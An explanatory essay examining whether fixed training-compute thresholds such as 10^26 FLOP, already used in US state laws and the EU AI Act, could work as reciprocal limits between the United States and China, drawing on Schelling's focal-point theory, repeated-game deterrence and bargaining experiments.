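# Fixed training-compute limits as reciprocal lines between the United States and China

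## Training compute and the numbers now written into law

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. Since 2023, governments in the United States and Europe have imposed legal duties at round-number thresholds of training compute, usually 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP. Some proposals for an international agreement would make such a threshold a maximum.

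### What a training run computes

A large language model is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers, called parameters. During training, the model processes text in short pieces called tokens and predicts each next token. The software measures the error in the prediction, and a second pass back through the model calculates how to adjust every parameter to reduce that error. This cycle repeats over trillions of tokens. Almost all of the chips' work is multiplication and addition, so a single count of operations describes a training run fairly well.

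There are two common ways to estimate that count. The first starts from the model. On the forward pass each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes two operations. The backward pass costs about twice as much, so four more. Hence:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training a model with one trillion parameters on 17 trillion tokens takes an estimated 6 × 10^12 × 1.7 × 10^13 operations, or just over 10^26. The formula leaves out some smaller computations. For models that use only some of their parameters for each token, the estimate should count only the parameters used per token.

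The second way ignores the model and looks at the machines:

training compute ≈ chips × time × peak speed × share of peak achieved

Here speed means operations per second, written FLOP/s, which people often confuse with FLOP, the total number of operations. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-review article, compares the amount of compute to the distance a car has travelled, which makes FLOP/s the car's speed. The last term accounts for the fact that chips never sustain their rated speed, because they spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another.

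Take a chip with a peak of 10^15 operations a second, about what Nvidia's H100 offers, and suppose it achieves 40% of that:

- Each chip performs 4 × 10^14 operations a second, or 1.44 × 10^18 an hour.
- Reaching 10^26 operations therefore takes about 69 million chip-hours.
- A cluster of 100,000 such chips gets there in 694 hours, or 29 days.

A run of 10^25 operations needs a tenth of this, and the same cluster finishes it in under three days. Heim (2024), in *(Training) Compute Thresholds*, assumes a price of $1.80 per H100-hour and calls that optimistic. At that price the 10^26 run costs about $125 million, excluding staff and earlier experiments.

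The answer depends on the share of peak performance the chips achieved. At 30%, the same cluster over the same 29 days would have done only 7.5 × 10^25 operations, putting the run below a 10^26 line. A developer can work out its efficiency from its logs, but an outsider who knows only the number of chips and the dates has to guess. Such guesses have become normal because, as Heim notes, developers used to publish the compute behind their models and now mostly keep it private for competitive reasons.

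### Why lawmakers chose compute

Regulators who want to catch dangerous models early cannot know what a model can do before it exists. Limits on training compute partly solve this problem, because a company planning a run on tens of thousands of chips must work out beforehand how many operations it will use. The company therefore knows before training whether a law with a compute threshold applies.

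Compute also tracks capability, up to a point. Researchers have found "scaling laws", regular curves along which a model's prediction error falls as developers increase compute, data and parameters together. The model's abilities improve less regularly. *The Role of Compute Thresholds* gives the example of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. Early versions scored close to zero on simple arithmetic, and performance then jumped at around 2 × 10^22 operations. Some researchers attribute such jumps to all-or-nothing scoring, which hides gradual improvement. Either way, a planned model's compute is a reasonable guide to its general capability but a poor guide to which dangerous skills it will have.

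The measure is fairly hard to game, too. A developer can tune a model to look worse or better on one benchmark without changing much else, whereas a developer who cuts compute, with methods held constant, gets a weaker model. (Methods do not hold constant, and that causes a good deal of trouble for any fixed number.)

A high threshold also affects only a few rich companies, not universities or small firms, because a training run of 10^26 operations costs about ten times as much as one of 10^25. However, Heim notes that chips get cheaper per operation every year, so more developers can gradually afford to reach any fixed threshold.

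Advocates of compute thresholds draw modest conclusions from these arguments. Heim wants thresholds to trigger closer scrutiny, but not to determine on their own which rules apply to a model. *The Role of Compute Thresholds* likewise treats the threshold as a filter and calls for a mechanism to update it. By September 2026, Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, was calling the idea that training compute determines capability "empirically false at the frontier", because developers now get much of a model's ability from how they run it. Ansari still considered thresholds useful as a first screen.

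### The thresholds and where they stand

President Biden set the first of these thresholds in Executive Order 14110 of 30 October 2023. The order applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data consisted mainly of biological sequences. Companies had to notify the federal government of such projects and share the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour. When Heim wrote in April 2024, no publicly known model had reached 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked the order when he returned to office in January 2025.

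The European Union's AI Act, adopted on 13 June 2024, sets a threshold ten times lower. Article 51 presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 operations, which brings extra duties for models with systemic risk. Heim stresses the word "presumed", because exceeding the threshold raises the question of a model's capabilities but does not have to settle it. Under the Act, the European Commission can amend the figure as technology changes. Ansari's September 2026 survey lists the threshold as in force and still at 10^25.

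In the United States, the initiative passed to the states. California's legislature approved a bill with a compute threshold, SB 1047, in 2024, but the governor vetoed it. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025), Governor Newsom signed a milder successor, SB 53, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect at the start of 2026. The statute, available in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines a "frontier model" as a broadly trained, general model that took more than 10^26 operations to train. The count includes later fine-tuning (further training of a finished model, usually on narrower data) and reinforcement learning, although what belongs in such a count is disputed.

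New York copied the definition almost word for word. Its governor signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 and a heavily negotiated amendment on 27 March 2026, as *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* recounts, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois became the third state when Governor Pritzker signed its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 6 July 2026, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) at the law firm Skadden. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* gives the Illinois threshold as 10^26, including later material modifications. The Illinois law also takes effect on 1 January 2027, but its main duties, a published safety framework and outside audits, start a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Lawyers disagree about whether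 the state laws form a patchwork (Levi and colleagues) or a de facto national standard (Davis Wright Tremaine), but all three states use the same compute threshold.

Congress has not passed a law with the same 10^26 threshold, but a bill containing it has been introduced. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026, with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, among the co-sponsors. *US HB9925* (2026), the bill's page on the legislative tracker LegiScan, shows no action after its referral to committee that day. The bill will lapse if it has not passed by the end of this Congress in early January 2027. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would let a Commerce Department official raise the threshold by regulation, and would require the official to consider doing so every two years, but would give the official no power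 to lower it. The bill would also displace closely related state laws.

The White House issued an order on advanced AI on 1 June 2026, the day before OpenAI published the policy blueprint that Khan (2026) analyses in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. The order may not set a compute threshold, since three months later Ansari's table of threshold regimes still listed only the revoked 2023 order for the United States. This is weak evidence, though, because the table also omits the state laws.

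None of these laws is Chinese. Heim wrote in 2024 that policy circles in China were discussing similar measures, but Ansari's 2026 table has no Chinese entry.

### Triggers and caps

The same compute threshold can serve as a reporting trigger or a cap. A reporting trigger requires developers who exceed the threshold to report, test or accept monitoring, and then lets them proceed. A cap forbids training above the threshold. The table lists what each American and European instrument requires.

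| Instrument | Number (operations) | Position in December 2026 | What a developer above the number must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 (10^23 for biological data) | Revoked | Notify the government; share red-team results |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | In force | Meet the extra duties for models with systemic risk, such as evaluation and incident reporting |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 | In force | Publish a transparency report; report critical incidents within 15 days; if large, publish a safety framework |
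| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 | Starts January 2027 | Much the same, with 72 hours for incidents; if large, also file a disclosure statement |
| Illinois SB 315 | 10^26 | Starts January 2027, main duties January 2028 | If large, publish a safety framework and undergo a yearly outside audit |
| Federal FRONTIER Act | 10^26 | Bill in committee | Publish a transparency report; report incidents; if large, register and undergo a yearly audit |

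("Large" means annual revenue above $500 million in California and New York. The federal bill combines revenue with spending on AI development.)

Every enacted number here is a reporting trigger. Under New York's law, no large developer may "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. The amended text from the New York State Senate requires the company to provide its names, addresses, principal owners and contact people, along with any other information the responsible office requests, and to pay a share of that office's costs. This is a registration requirement rather than a cap, so a company that files and pays may train a model of any size.

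The FRONTIER Act comes closer to creating a power to stop a training run. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), section 8 would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend development of a frontier model after finding in writing that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A final order would last 90 days, and renewing it would require a new finding. The compute threshold determines which models the Secretary can suspend, but even a run a hundred times over it would go ahead without such a finding.

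Compute is a proxy for risk, and its errors do more harm under a cap than under a trigger. If a harmless model exceeds the threshold, a trigger requires its developer to write some reports, while a cap prevents the model from being built. If a dangerous model stays below the threshold, a government relying on a trigger misses a report it would have liked to have, but it still has its other laws. Under a cap between rivals, one side has obtained, without breaking the rules, what both agreed to forgo. Heim and others argue for using compute as a filter, so their case does not extend to a cap without further argument.

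The United States and China could agree to tell each other about every training run above a compute limit, without banning any. Even that would require more than any of the laws above. Under California's law, companies send quarterly summaries of the risks from models they use internally to a state emergency office. The statute exempts those summaries from public-records requests, so China learns very little from them.

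Domestic thresholds also depend on courts and legislatures, and the United States and China share neither. New York's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and a court can order payment. A legislature that picks a bad number can replace it. Nobody can fine the United States or China for training a model that is too large, and neither country can change a shared number alone.

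A reciprocal limit is one that each state keeps because, and for as long as, the other keeps it. A fixed amount of training compute could work as such a limit between the United States and China, whether as a cap or as a shared duty to declare, only if several conditions held. Both governments would have to see the same number as the natural place to stop and agree on what counts as crossing it. Each would need a way to tell whether the other had crossed it, and each would have to give up something by staying below it. The number would also have to keep representing roughly the same thing for as long as the agreement lasted.

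## What makes a limit one that rivals can settle on

The economist Schelling (1960) tried to explain in *The Strategy of Conflict* how rivals with no authority above them come to expect each other to keep a limit. He started with an easier problem, in which two people want the same thing but cannot talk to each other.

### Finding the same answer without talking

Schelling asked an informal sample of people how they would meet a stranger in New York City if neither knew where to go, they could not contact each other, and each knew the other had the same problem. More than half chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and almost everyone chose noon. Schelling noted that the choice of station may have reflected where he found his sample, in New Haven, Connecticut. When he asked 42 people to match a partner by naming heads or tails, 36 said heads.

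If two people must name the same side of a coin without talking, heads is no better than tails, but it works because each looks for the answer the other expects him to look for, and heads comes to mind first. Thomas Schelling called such an answer a focal point. It must be both prominent and unique. In one experiment, people had to find a partner on a map showing a single house and many crossroads. The eleven who went to the house all met, while the four who went to a crossroads picked four different ones.

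The method still works, up to a point, when interests conflict. Schelling calls this tacit bargaining, in which the parties want different outcomes, cannot negotiate, and would all lose from failing to agree. In his example, two commanders each want as much territory as possible, but neither wants a fight. Each must order troops to a line on the map without knowing the other's orders, and they avoid a clash only if they choose the same line. More than 60% of the people playing each side chose the river. Among those who chose another line, only one of the 56 possible pairings avoided a clash. A road might have served equally well, but the map had several roads and only one river.

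A boundary along a river can give one commander much better land, but the other accepts it because he has no reason to expect his opponent to stop at any other line. A focal point can therefore be unfair and still hold, as long as the disadvantaged side would be worse off without an agreement.

### "No gas" and "some gas"

The European powers kept poison gas out of the fighting in the Second World War, and Schelling used the case to explain which limits survive between enemies. Neither side had to guess what "no gas" meant. Allowing some gas would have raised questions of how much, where and against whom. They might have allowed it only against soldiers, only for the defender, or only after a warning. Some of these rules might have been fairer than a complete ban, but each side would have had to guess which rule the other had in mind, and one wrong guess might have ended the restraint altogether.

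Schelling returned to the subject in his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, which Isegoria's *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries* (2026) excerpts at length. The European belligerents of the Second World War had signed a protocol against chemical weapons in 1925, but he did not think this explained their restraint. The protocol gave them a rule that each could keep as long as the other did. He then asked why two nuclear powers that tried to allow ten nuclear weapons would not allow eleven, or twenty. A state that has struck one exceptional target will soon find a second that is almost as compelling. When a limit is a matter of degree, the parties may never settle on the same amount, and if they do, each small step past it looks too minor to justify ending the agreement.

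Of his examples, the closest to a compute cap is a limit on the weight of ordinary bombs. He doubted that anyone would expect both sides in a war to stop at one ton of TNT, or at ten. But everybody treats a small nuclear bomb as different from TNT with the same explosive power.

A cap on training compute looks more like the limit on TNT. A run of 1.1 × 10^26 operations uses the same chips and software as a run of 9 × 10^25, and nobody could reliably tell from the finished models which run was larger. If one state exceeds a cap of 10^26 by 10 percent, the other has to decide whether to abandon the agreement over 10 percent. If it lets the excess pass, it faces the same decision at 20 percent, with a weaker case for objecting.

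Even so, Schelling thought that some lines on a continuous scale could hold. The thirty-eighth parallel, near which the Korean War ended in stalemate, is only a line of latitude, but it is on everybody's map. A negotiator who retreats from demanding 60% to 50% can hold firm there, whereas at 49% the other side will expect him to keep conceding. People see each of these points as different in kind from its neighbours, although the difference comes from how they draw maps and count. A compute figure could also hold if both governments saw it the way people see 50%. People's habits with round numbers give some reason to think the governments might.

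### Whether it matters when the parties can talk

The United States and China can send delegations, and lawyers can define an operation, a training run and a breach, so neither side has to guess at the other's proposals. This weakens the analogy with gas considerably. Schelling acknowledged, in the passages that Isegoria reproduces, that negotiators with enough time and legal help could have drawn a line across Korea almost anywhere.

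Schelling thought that focal points shape open negotiations too. Suppose both governments would prefer any cap between 10^25 and 10^27 to no agreement. At any cap in that range, at least one of them would accept a worse one rather than lose the deal, and the other knows it. Schelling wrote of such a range in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), "There is no resting place." Payoffs alone therefore cannot explain why the concessions stop. Each side must come to believe that the other will concede no further, and a conspicuous point can create that belief.

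As evidence, Schelling cited long negotiations over complicated formulas that ended in equal shares or in the terms of an earlier, logically irrelevant settlement. Several oil-royalty agreements in the Middle East, for example, converged on 50-50 within a few years of the Second World War. He also made a more formal argument about deadlines. If talks must end at midnight, there is a last moment when both parties act and neither has time to reply, so they are back in tacit bargaining. If both know what they would get at that point, neither has a reason to accept less beforehand.

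Negotiators can influence which answer looks obvious, and Thomas Schelling thought much of their skill lay in doing so. He asked pairs of people with incomes of $100 and $150 to divide a $25 tax without communicating. Most settled on $10 and $15, in proportion to income. When he added family sizes and spending habits to the question, most chose an equal split. He suggested that a negotiator who dislikes the obvious answer can therefore find multiple definitions for every term until the answer stops being obvious. Negotiators could do this to a compute limit in many ways, because experts already dispute which computation should count toward it.

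### Norms, red lines and compromises

People follow a norm because they think it right or because they fear disapproval, whereas a focal point requires only that each party expects the other to act on it. *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict* (Myerson 2009) gives an example in which two people can each claim an asset worth 99. If both claim it, they fight and each loses 1. If only one claims it, that person gets 99 and the other gets nothing. If custom treats the first person as the owner, the second expects the first to claim the asset and does better to defer, since claiming it too would lose 1. This holds even if neither of them cares about justice, so a norm can create a focal point among people who do not believe in the norm.

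A red line, in the usual sense, rests on one party's threat, and that party can put it wherever it likes. Schelling describes a buyer who thinks a house is worth $20,000 and makes a binding bet with a third party to forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. A seller who knows about the bet must take $16,000 or lose the sale. The figure does not have to be prominent, because the bet would commit the buyer just as well if he had picked $16,311. Similarly, a government could draw a red line by threatening sanctions over every foreign training run above some size, without limiting its own training.

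Two governments with different estimates of the danger would disagree about the optimal compromise, the limit that best balances the danger avoided against the benefits given up. If one calculated that this was 4 × 10^25 operations, it could not expect the other to stop there. For this reason Schelling accepted that the only limit on which rivals can converge may be a nuisance to both.

### When keeping a limit pays

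The argument so far depends on the assumption that both sides prefer a shared limit to none and will keep it once they have found it. With training compute, each state would also be tempted to cheat. Game theorists study this temptation with models in which the parties face the same choice repeatedly.

Divide time into equal periods. While both states keep the limit, each receives a benefit R (for restraint) every period. While both ignore it, each receives P (for the price of racing), which is lower. A state that breaks the limit while the other keeps it receives T (for temptation), which is higher than R. Suppose the other state notices the breach k periods after it starts, and both race from then on. Finally, δ is the weight a state gives to the next period compared with the present one, between 0 and 1. A state that keeps the limit forever receives a total of

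R / (1 − δ)

and a state that breaks it receives T for k periods and P afterwards, which comes to

T(1 − δ^k) / (1 − δ) + δ^k P / (1 − δ).

Keeping the limit is at least as good when the first total is no smaller than the second. Multiplying through by (1 − δ) and rearranging gives

δ^k ≥ (T − R) / (T − P).

With T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and δ = 0.9, the right-hand side is 2/4, or 0.5. With a delay of six periods, the left-hand side is 0.9^6 = 0.53, so restraint holds. With a delay of seven, it is 0.48, and cheating gives the higher payoff. Keeping the limit is worth 30 in total, compared with 28.7 for a breach that stays hidden for six periods and 30.9 for one hidden for seven.

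Nobody has measured these quantities for the United States or China, and the example only illustrates how they interact. Small changes in the situation can shorten the tolerable delay a lot:

| Case | Longest delay that restraint survives |
|---|---|
| T = 5, R = 3, P = 1, δ = 0.9 | 6 periods |
| A more patient state (δ = 0.95) | 13 periods |
| A bigger prize for cheating (T = 9) | 2 periods |
| Less benefit from mutual restraint (R = 1.5) | 1 period |
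| The cheater keeps a lead after discovery (2.5 a period instead of 1) | 2 periods |

The last case matters most for AI. An army that uses gas and then stops has gained only what the attack achieved, but a state that secretly trains a larger model still has the model after its rival finds out, and can use it in the race that follows. If that lead is worth as much per period as mutual restraint, the state gains by cheating however quickly its rival notices. The formula also leaves out false alarms, which could end an agreement that both sides were keeping.

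When the condition holds, restraint is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither side gains by changing its own behaviour while the other's stays the same. But racing is an equilibrium too, because a state that stops alone only falls behind. Many limits usually satisfy the condition as well. If 10^26 does, then 9 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26 probably do too. Myerson describes focal points as the way people come to expect one equilibrium among several. He warns reformers that if a leader directs everyone's expectations to a plan that is not an equilibrium, people who do better by deviating will undo it. Two governments could agree that 10^26 is the obvious number, sign a treaty, and both exceed it in secret because neither could catch the other in time.

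### What happens in the laboratory

Since Schelling's informal surveys, economists have tested focal points with real money. Players coordinate well when their interests coincide, but the results are mixed when they do not. In *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited*, Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2008) had pairs of players choose between two ways of dividing money, labelled X and Y. The players received the money only if both chose the same division. The figures below come from a review by Isoni, Sugden and Zheng (2020), *Focal Points in Experimental Bargaining Games*.

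When both options paid each player $5, 76% chose X, and two players drawn at random would have matched 64% of the time. The experimenters then made one option pay the first player more and the other pay the second player more. A ten-cent difference was enough to make the label almost useless for coordination. With payoffs of $5.10 and $5, only 52% chose X and the matching rate fell to 38%, below the 50% expected from tossing coins. The rate was 46% at $6 and $5, and 47% at $10 and $5.

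Parravano and Poulsen (2015) ran similar games with payoffs a tenth as large and three times as large. Higher stakes improved coordination when the players' payoffs were equal but made no difference when they were unequal.

The X and Y labels had nothing to do with the players, but bargainers usually have some connection to what they are bargaining over. So Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues (2013), in *Focal points in tacit bargaining problems*, showed each pair a grid with a base for each player and discs worth money in between. Players silently claimed discs, and if both claimed the same one, neither earned anything. The obvious cue was to take the disc nearer one's own base. With discs worth £6 and £5, more than three quarters of the players did so, and pairs earned about 65% of the available money, compared with 49% when the discs lay at equal distances. With discs worth £8 and £3, the figures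 were 51% and 46%. With discs worth £10 and £1, the cue made no significant difference. The focal point helped players coordinate when their conflict of interest was small, but helped less as the conflict grew.

The experiment most relevant to a negotiated treaty let the players communicate. In *Efficiency, Equality, and Labeling* by Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues (2014), 312 students each played 18 games from a set of 30, with 90 seconds per game to make and withdraw claims on screen. They mostly ignored the layout and looked for the most equal division that left no money unclaimed. In three of the games, the layout pointed to a more unequal split than necessary, such as £8 to £3 when £6 to £5 was available. None of the 72 pairs who played each of these games agreed to that split.

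The layout mattered only as a tie-breaker. When the best available split was £6 to £5, pairs decided who got the £6 the way the layout suggested in 58% of cases in one set of sessions and 69% in another. More unequal splits also made pairs less likely to agree. Between 2% and 4% of pairs ended with nothing when the choice was £6 to £5, compared with between 19% and 24% when it was £8 to £3.

Another experiment, in *Novel evidence of team reasoning in spatially-framed experimental bargaining games* (Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues, 2025), bears on cheating. It changed the rule so that players kept every disc that only they had claimed, which meant that claiming everything could never leave a player worse off. Between 35% and 63% of the 100 participants, depending on the game, claimed everything. That is fewer than pure self-interest predicts, and those who held back tended to favour the discs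 nearer to them. But a treaty would not last long if a third or more of its parties broke it at once.

Students playing a single anonymous round for a few pounds are in a very different position from two governments bargaining over several years. Governments can explain themselves, build up a record and write a number into law until officials on both sides take it for granted. They also decide in committees, and the 2020 review reports that pairs of people deciding together chose the focal option more often than individuals did. Other findings in the review suggest that governments would find it harder to settle on a focal limit. Players who did not know what the discs were worth to the other person used the cue less, and governments know little about what a given amount of compute is worth to a rival. A study of American and Indian players found that the Indians followed a cue towards an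 unequal split more readily, so the same number might not appeal equally to both governments.

The players' order of priorities in the negotiated games is the finding most likely to carry over. They first considered who would get what, and used how conspicuous an option was only to choose between options that were nearly as good as each other. This fits Schelling's own caveat, cited in the 2025 study, that focal points can settle a conflict of interest when it is small relative to the gains from agreeing.

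The historical cases are larger but harder to interpret. Fear of retaliation, or doubts about how useful gas would be, could explain the restraint in using gas during the Second World War even if the simplicity of the rule played no part. Schelling wrote that the cases of gas and Korea were better evidence than his theory that limits in war are possible. He offered the theory as a guide to where the terms of an agreement might lie, and did not estimate how likely the parties were to reach one.

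### Five tests for a shared number

The first two tests concern whether both governments can converge on the same limit. *Prominence* requires one number to stand out to both, so that each expects the other to stop there. A second, equally conspicuous number can prevent this. Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2024), in *Failing to utilize potentially effective focal points*, asked students to match a partner by choosing among two American presidents and a Chinese city. With two obscure presidents and Tianjin, 64% picked the city, the odd one out. With Lincoln, Washington and Shanghai, the choices split almost evenly and the students did no better than chance. Governments choosing between two famous thresholds might have the same difficulty, although they can discuss the choice with each other.

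A limit has *clarity* when both governments would agree on whether any given training run is allowed. With gas, they could settle what counted by chemistry. With compute, the same cluster running for the same number of days can finish on either side of the line, depending on how efficiently its chips work. Careful drafting can make up for some lack of prominence and clarity, since the parties can choose a number that doesn't stand out and define it at length. But a government that wants to exceed the limit can dispute each added definition.

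A limit fails on *observability* if breaches take too long to discover, and better treaty wording cannot fix that. Restraint can survive only a certain delay between a breach and its discovery, and the state more tempted to breach determines how long that delay can be. Inspections help only if they would reveal a breach within that time.

*Two-sidedness* means that each state gives something up by staying below the number and gains more from the other's restraint. If one state could not reach the number anyway, its rival gains nothing from its compliance and has no reason to fear its threat to abandon the limit. Setting the same number for both states does not guarantee two-sidedness. In a 1979 experiment described in the 2020 review, two players divided 100 points, each worth a 1% chance of winning a personal prize. When each knew only their own prize, they mostly split the points 50-50.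 When they knew both prizes, they often equalised the expected winnings instead, which for prizes of $5 and $20 would mean 80 points for the player with the $5 prize and 20 for the other. Two governments may likewise accept an identical cap until they work out how much each of them gives up.

*Durability* is necessary because the calculation above uses the same R, T and P in every period. If both states expect the limit to stop being worth keeping in some future year, the threat of ending it won't deter violations the year before, or, by the same reasoning, the year before that. Time can also strengthen a limit. Isegoria quotes President Johnson saying in 1964 that no nation had "loosed the atom against another" for nineteen years, and Schelling's comment that the nineteen years were themselves part of the reason. But a nuclear explosion was the same kind of event in 1964 as in 1945. If the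 danger of training with a given number of operations changes, the two governments can keep a familiar line that means less each year, or change it and reopen the argument about where to stop.

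## Why powers of ten, and which one

A limit on training compute will probably have to be a power of ten to pass the test of prominence, but there are several to choose from, and they look much alike.

### The pull of round numbers

Training runs differ so much in size that researchers compare them on logarithmic scales, where each equal step multiplies the amount of compute by ten. Powers of ten are the marks on such a scale. People who negotiate over AI will already know two of them, because EU law uses 10^25 and laws in three American states use 10^26.

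Bargainers generally like round numbers. In *Precise offers are potent anchors*, Mason, Lee and colleagues examined 356 opening offers made by executives and business students in class exercises. Of these, 48% had one significant digit, as in $500 or $50,000,000, and 49% had two. Nobody named a price to the dollar. This habit narrows the choice of a compute limit less than the logarithmic scale does, since 3 × 10^26 has one significant digit, just as 10^26 does.

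A round offer also signals something about the person making it. Backus, Blake and Tadelis (2019), in *On the Empirical Content of Cheap-Talk Signaling*, studied eBay listings that let buyers haggle. Items priced at an exact multiple of $100 drew offers 8–12% lower than items at nearby prices did, but were 15–25% more likely to sell. In the 2016 draft, which covers 10.5 million listings of collectibles, they also show that sellers with round prices accepted low offers more readily. They conclude that sellers use round prices to signal that they are in a hurry, and that buyers understand the signal.

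Mason and colleagues found something similar when 130 pairs of people negotiated over a car. On average, sellers asked for $4,235 above a round opening offer and $3,197 above a precise one. Final prices hardly differed, partly because buyers who made precise offers had started higher. In another experiment, people assumed that a negotiator who named a precise figure knew more about the value of the goods.

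So if Washington opened with 10^26, Beijing might take it for a rough first bid and push back. 1.4 × 10^26 with a calculation behind it could look firmer. But these results mostly concern how bargaining starts, and Schelling's claim was about where it ends. Backus and colleagues mention an argument from a study of house sales that round numbers must help people reach a deal, because agreed prices are so often round.

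There is less evidence from diplomacy. Mikhail Troitskiy reviewed arms control agreements in the journal PIN•Points (2015) and judged that only a small share of the numbers in them were focal points. He argues that the parties usually settle what their weapons are for first, and then agree on numbers fairly easily. The New START treaty of 2010 limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed warheads each until it expired in February 2026. Senior negotiators said that this ceiling was not hard to agree on, because neither side thought it was giving up much. The power of ten that came closest to being a focal point was 1,000 warheads, which people in both Washington and Moscow treated as the minimum for a nuclear superpower. President Obama proposed a cut to roughly that level in 2013, but Russia did not endorse it, citing American missile defences.

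In 1996 the United States and China were negotiating the treaty that bans nuclear tests, and had to decide how many of the 51 members of its council must vote for an inspection. According to a chapter on diplomacy in Schuessler and van der Rijt's *Focal Points in Negotiation* (2019), the Americans held out for a simple majority, 26, and the Chinese for two thirds, 34. Both numbers were obvious choices, and each suited the side that proposed it. China then offered three fifths, or 31, and they settled on 30, which is halfway between the opening positions and has no other merit. Governments that can talk do not need a number to be conspicuous in advance, provided they can find some way to split the remaining difference.

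### Round in which unit?

The eBay study tested whether a price's roundness depends on the currency in which buyers see it. British sellers can show their listings to American buyers, whose search results give the price in dollars at that day's exchange rate. A price of £100 therefore looks round to a British buyer but arbitrary to an American one. Backus and colleagues compared 2.3 million offers on about 600,000 such listings. The round price lowered British offers relative to American offers by about £2 at £100 and by between £15 and £19 at £500. The Americans could see the price in pounds once they clicked on an item, which probably shrank the difference. The quality of the goods can't explain the gap, since both groups were bidding on the same goods.

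Training compute can be expressed in several ways, and a number that is round in one may not be round in another. The run of 10^26 operations worked out earlier comes to about 69 million chip-hours, an unlikely choice for a limit. Engineers who count a multiplication and the addition that follows it as one operation would call the same run 5 × 10^25. In powers of two, which computer engineers also use, it is about 2^86.4. Even among powers of ten, 10^26 is not the most conspicuous, because the international system of units has prefixes for 10^24 (yotta) and 10^27 (ronna) but none for 10^25 or 10^26.

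The objection is weaker than it looks if both governments already think in operations, and every law described so far uses that unit. The pound price influenced British buyers because they saw it in pounds. But a government that dislikes 10^26 could propose a limit in chips, megawatts, dollars, or cluster speed, each of which has its own round numbers.

Something similar happened in the talks on conventional forces in Europe. The Soviet Union had more troops and weapons there than NATO and, as Troitskiy recounts, wanted both sides to cut by the same proportion. The West wanted both sides to end up with equal totals. Both principles were simple and arguably fair, but they produced different sets of obvious numbers. The dispute ended after Mikhail Gorbachev decided in 1988 that the Soviet Union could not afford the forces anyway.

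### Between the marks and beyond them

Powers of ten are so far apart that the caps both governments would accept may all fall between two of them. For example, if the caps that both prefer to no agreement run from 2 × 10^25 to 8 × 10^25, no power of ten is acceptable to both. The chance of this depends on r, the highest cap in the range divided by the lowest. If the range is equally likely to begin anywhere on the logarithmic scale, the chance that it contains a power of ten is log₁₀(r) for r up to 10. For larger r it always contains at least one, and the chance of a second is log₁₀(r) − 1 for r up to 100.

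| Highest acceptable cap ÷ lowest | No power of ten | Exactly one | Two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 70% | 30% | – |
| 3 | 52% | 48% | – |
| 5 | 30% | 70% | – |
| 10 | – | 100% | – |
| 30 | – | 52% | 48% |
| 100 | – | – | 100% |

Powers of ten therefore do the job best when the range is about tenfold. If it is much narrower, the governments will probably have to settle on something like 3 × 10^25, and if it is much wider they have to choose between two marks that are equally round. (The real range is unknown, and governments would have good reasons to hide it.)

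Splitting the difference, which rescued the test-ban talks, works less well for compute caps because the midpoint depends on the scale used. Everyone would agree that 30 is halfway between 26 votes and 34. But if one government asks for a cap of 10^25 and the other for 10^27, the midpoint is 10^26 on a logarithmic scale and about 5 × 10^26 on an ordinary one. The side that wants the higher cap will prefer the ordinary average, and can argue with some justice that this is what everybody means by halfway.

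If one party breaks a limit of 10^26, the next round number is 10^27, but the parties would have no more reason to expect each other to stop there than they had at 10^26, since 10^28 is just as round. Troitskiy calls a focal point with a rival nearby "non-equilibrium", a description that fits every power of ten. Such points can last for decades, he notes, but somebody is more likely to challenge them by appealing to the rival.

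In a story from the same chapter of Schuessler and van der Rijt's collection, French officials drawing the border between Mauritania and what is now Mali chose a river as the natural line and asked its name. The answer was *wadou*, the local word for any river that runs only part of the year, and the area had many. A power of ten has the same defect. "Stop at the round number" could mean any of several numbers, so both sides still have to know which one.

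### The caps proposed so far

Researchers and campaigners have proposed different caps on training compute since 2023. In *Taking control*, Miotti (2023) proposed a global ban on training above 10^24 operations, except by an international consortium that would do the dangerous research. He described 10^24 as about the size of ChatGPT. He argued that systems of that scale already matched people on many intellectual tests, that some experts expected human-level AI within a few years, and that the great majority of AI development needs far less compute. A draft treaty, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), borrows principles from the treaties on nuclear proliferation and chemical weapons. A later review, *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), attributes the plan to let only a consortium train above 10^24 to Miotti and Wasil. It also describes a proposal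 by Bilge under which only a joint international laboratory could train models above 10^23 operations, and nobody could train models above 2.5 × 10^25.

The most detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to halt progress towards superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than people at every intellectual task. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) drafts an agreement that the United States and China would lead. It would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and further training of an existing model (post-training) above 10^23. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring. The parties could change these numbers.

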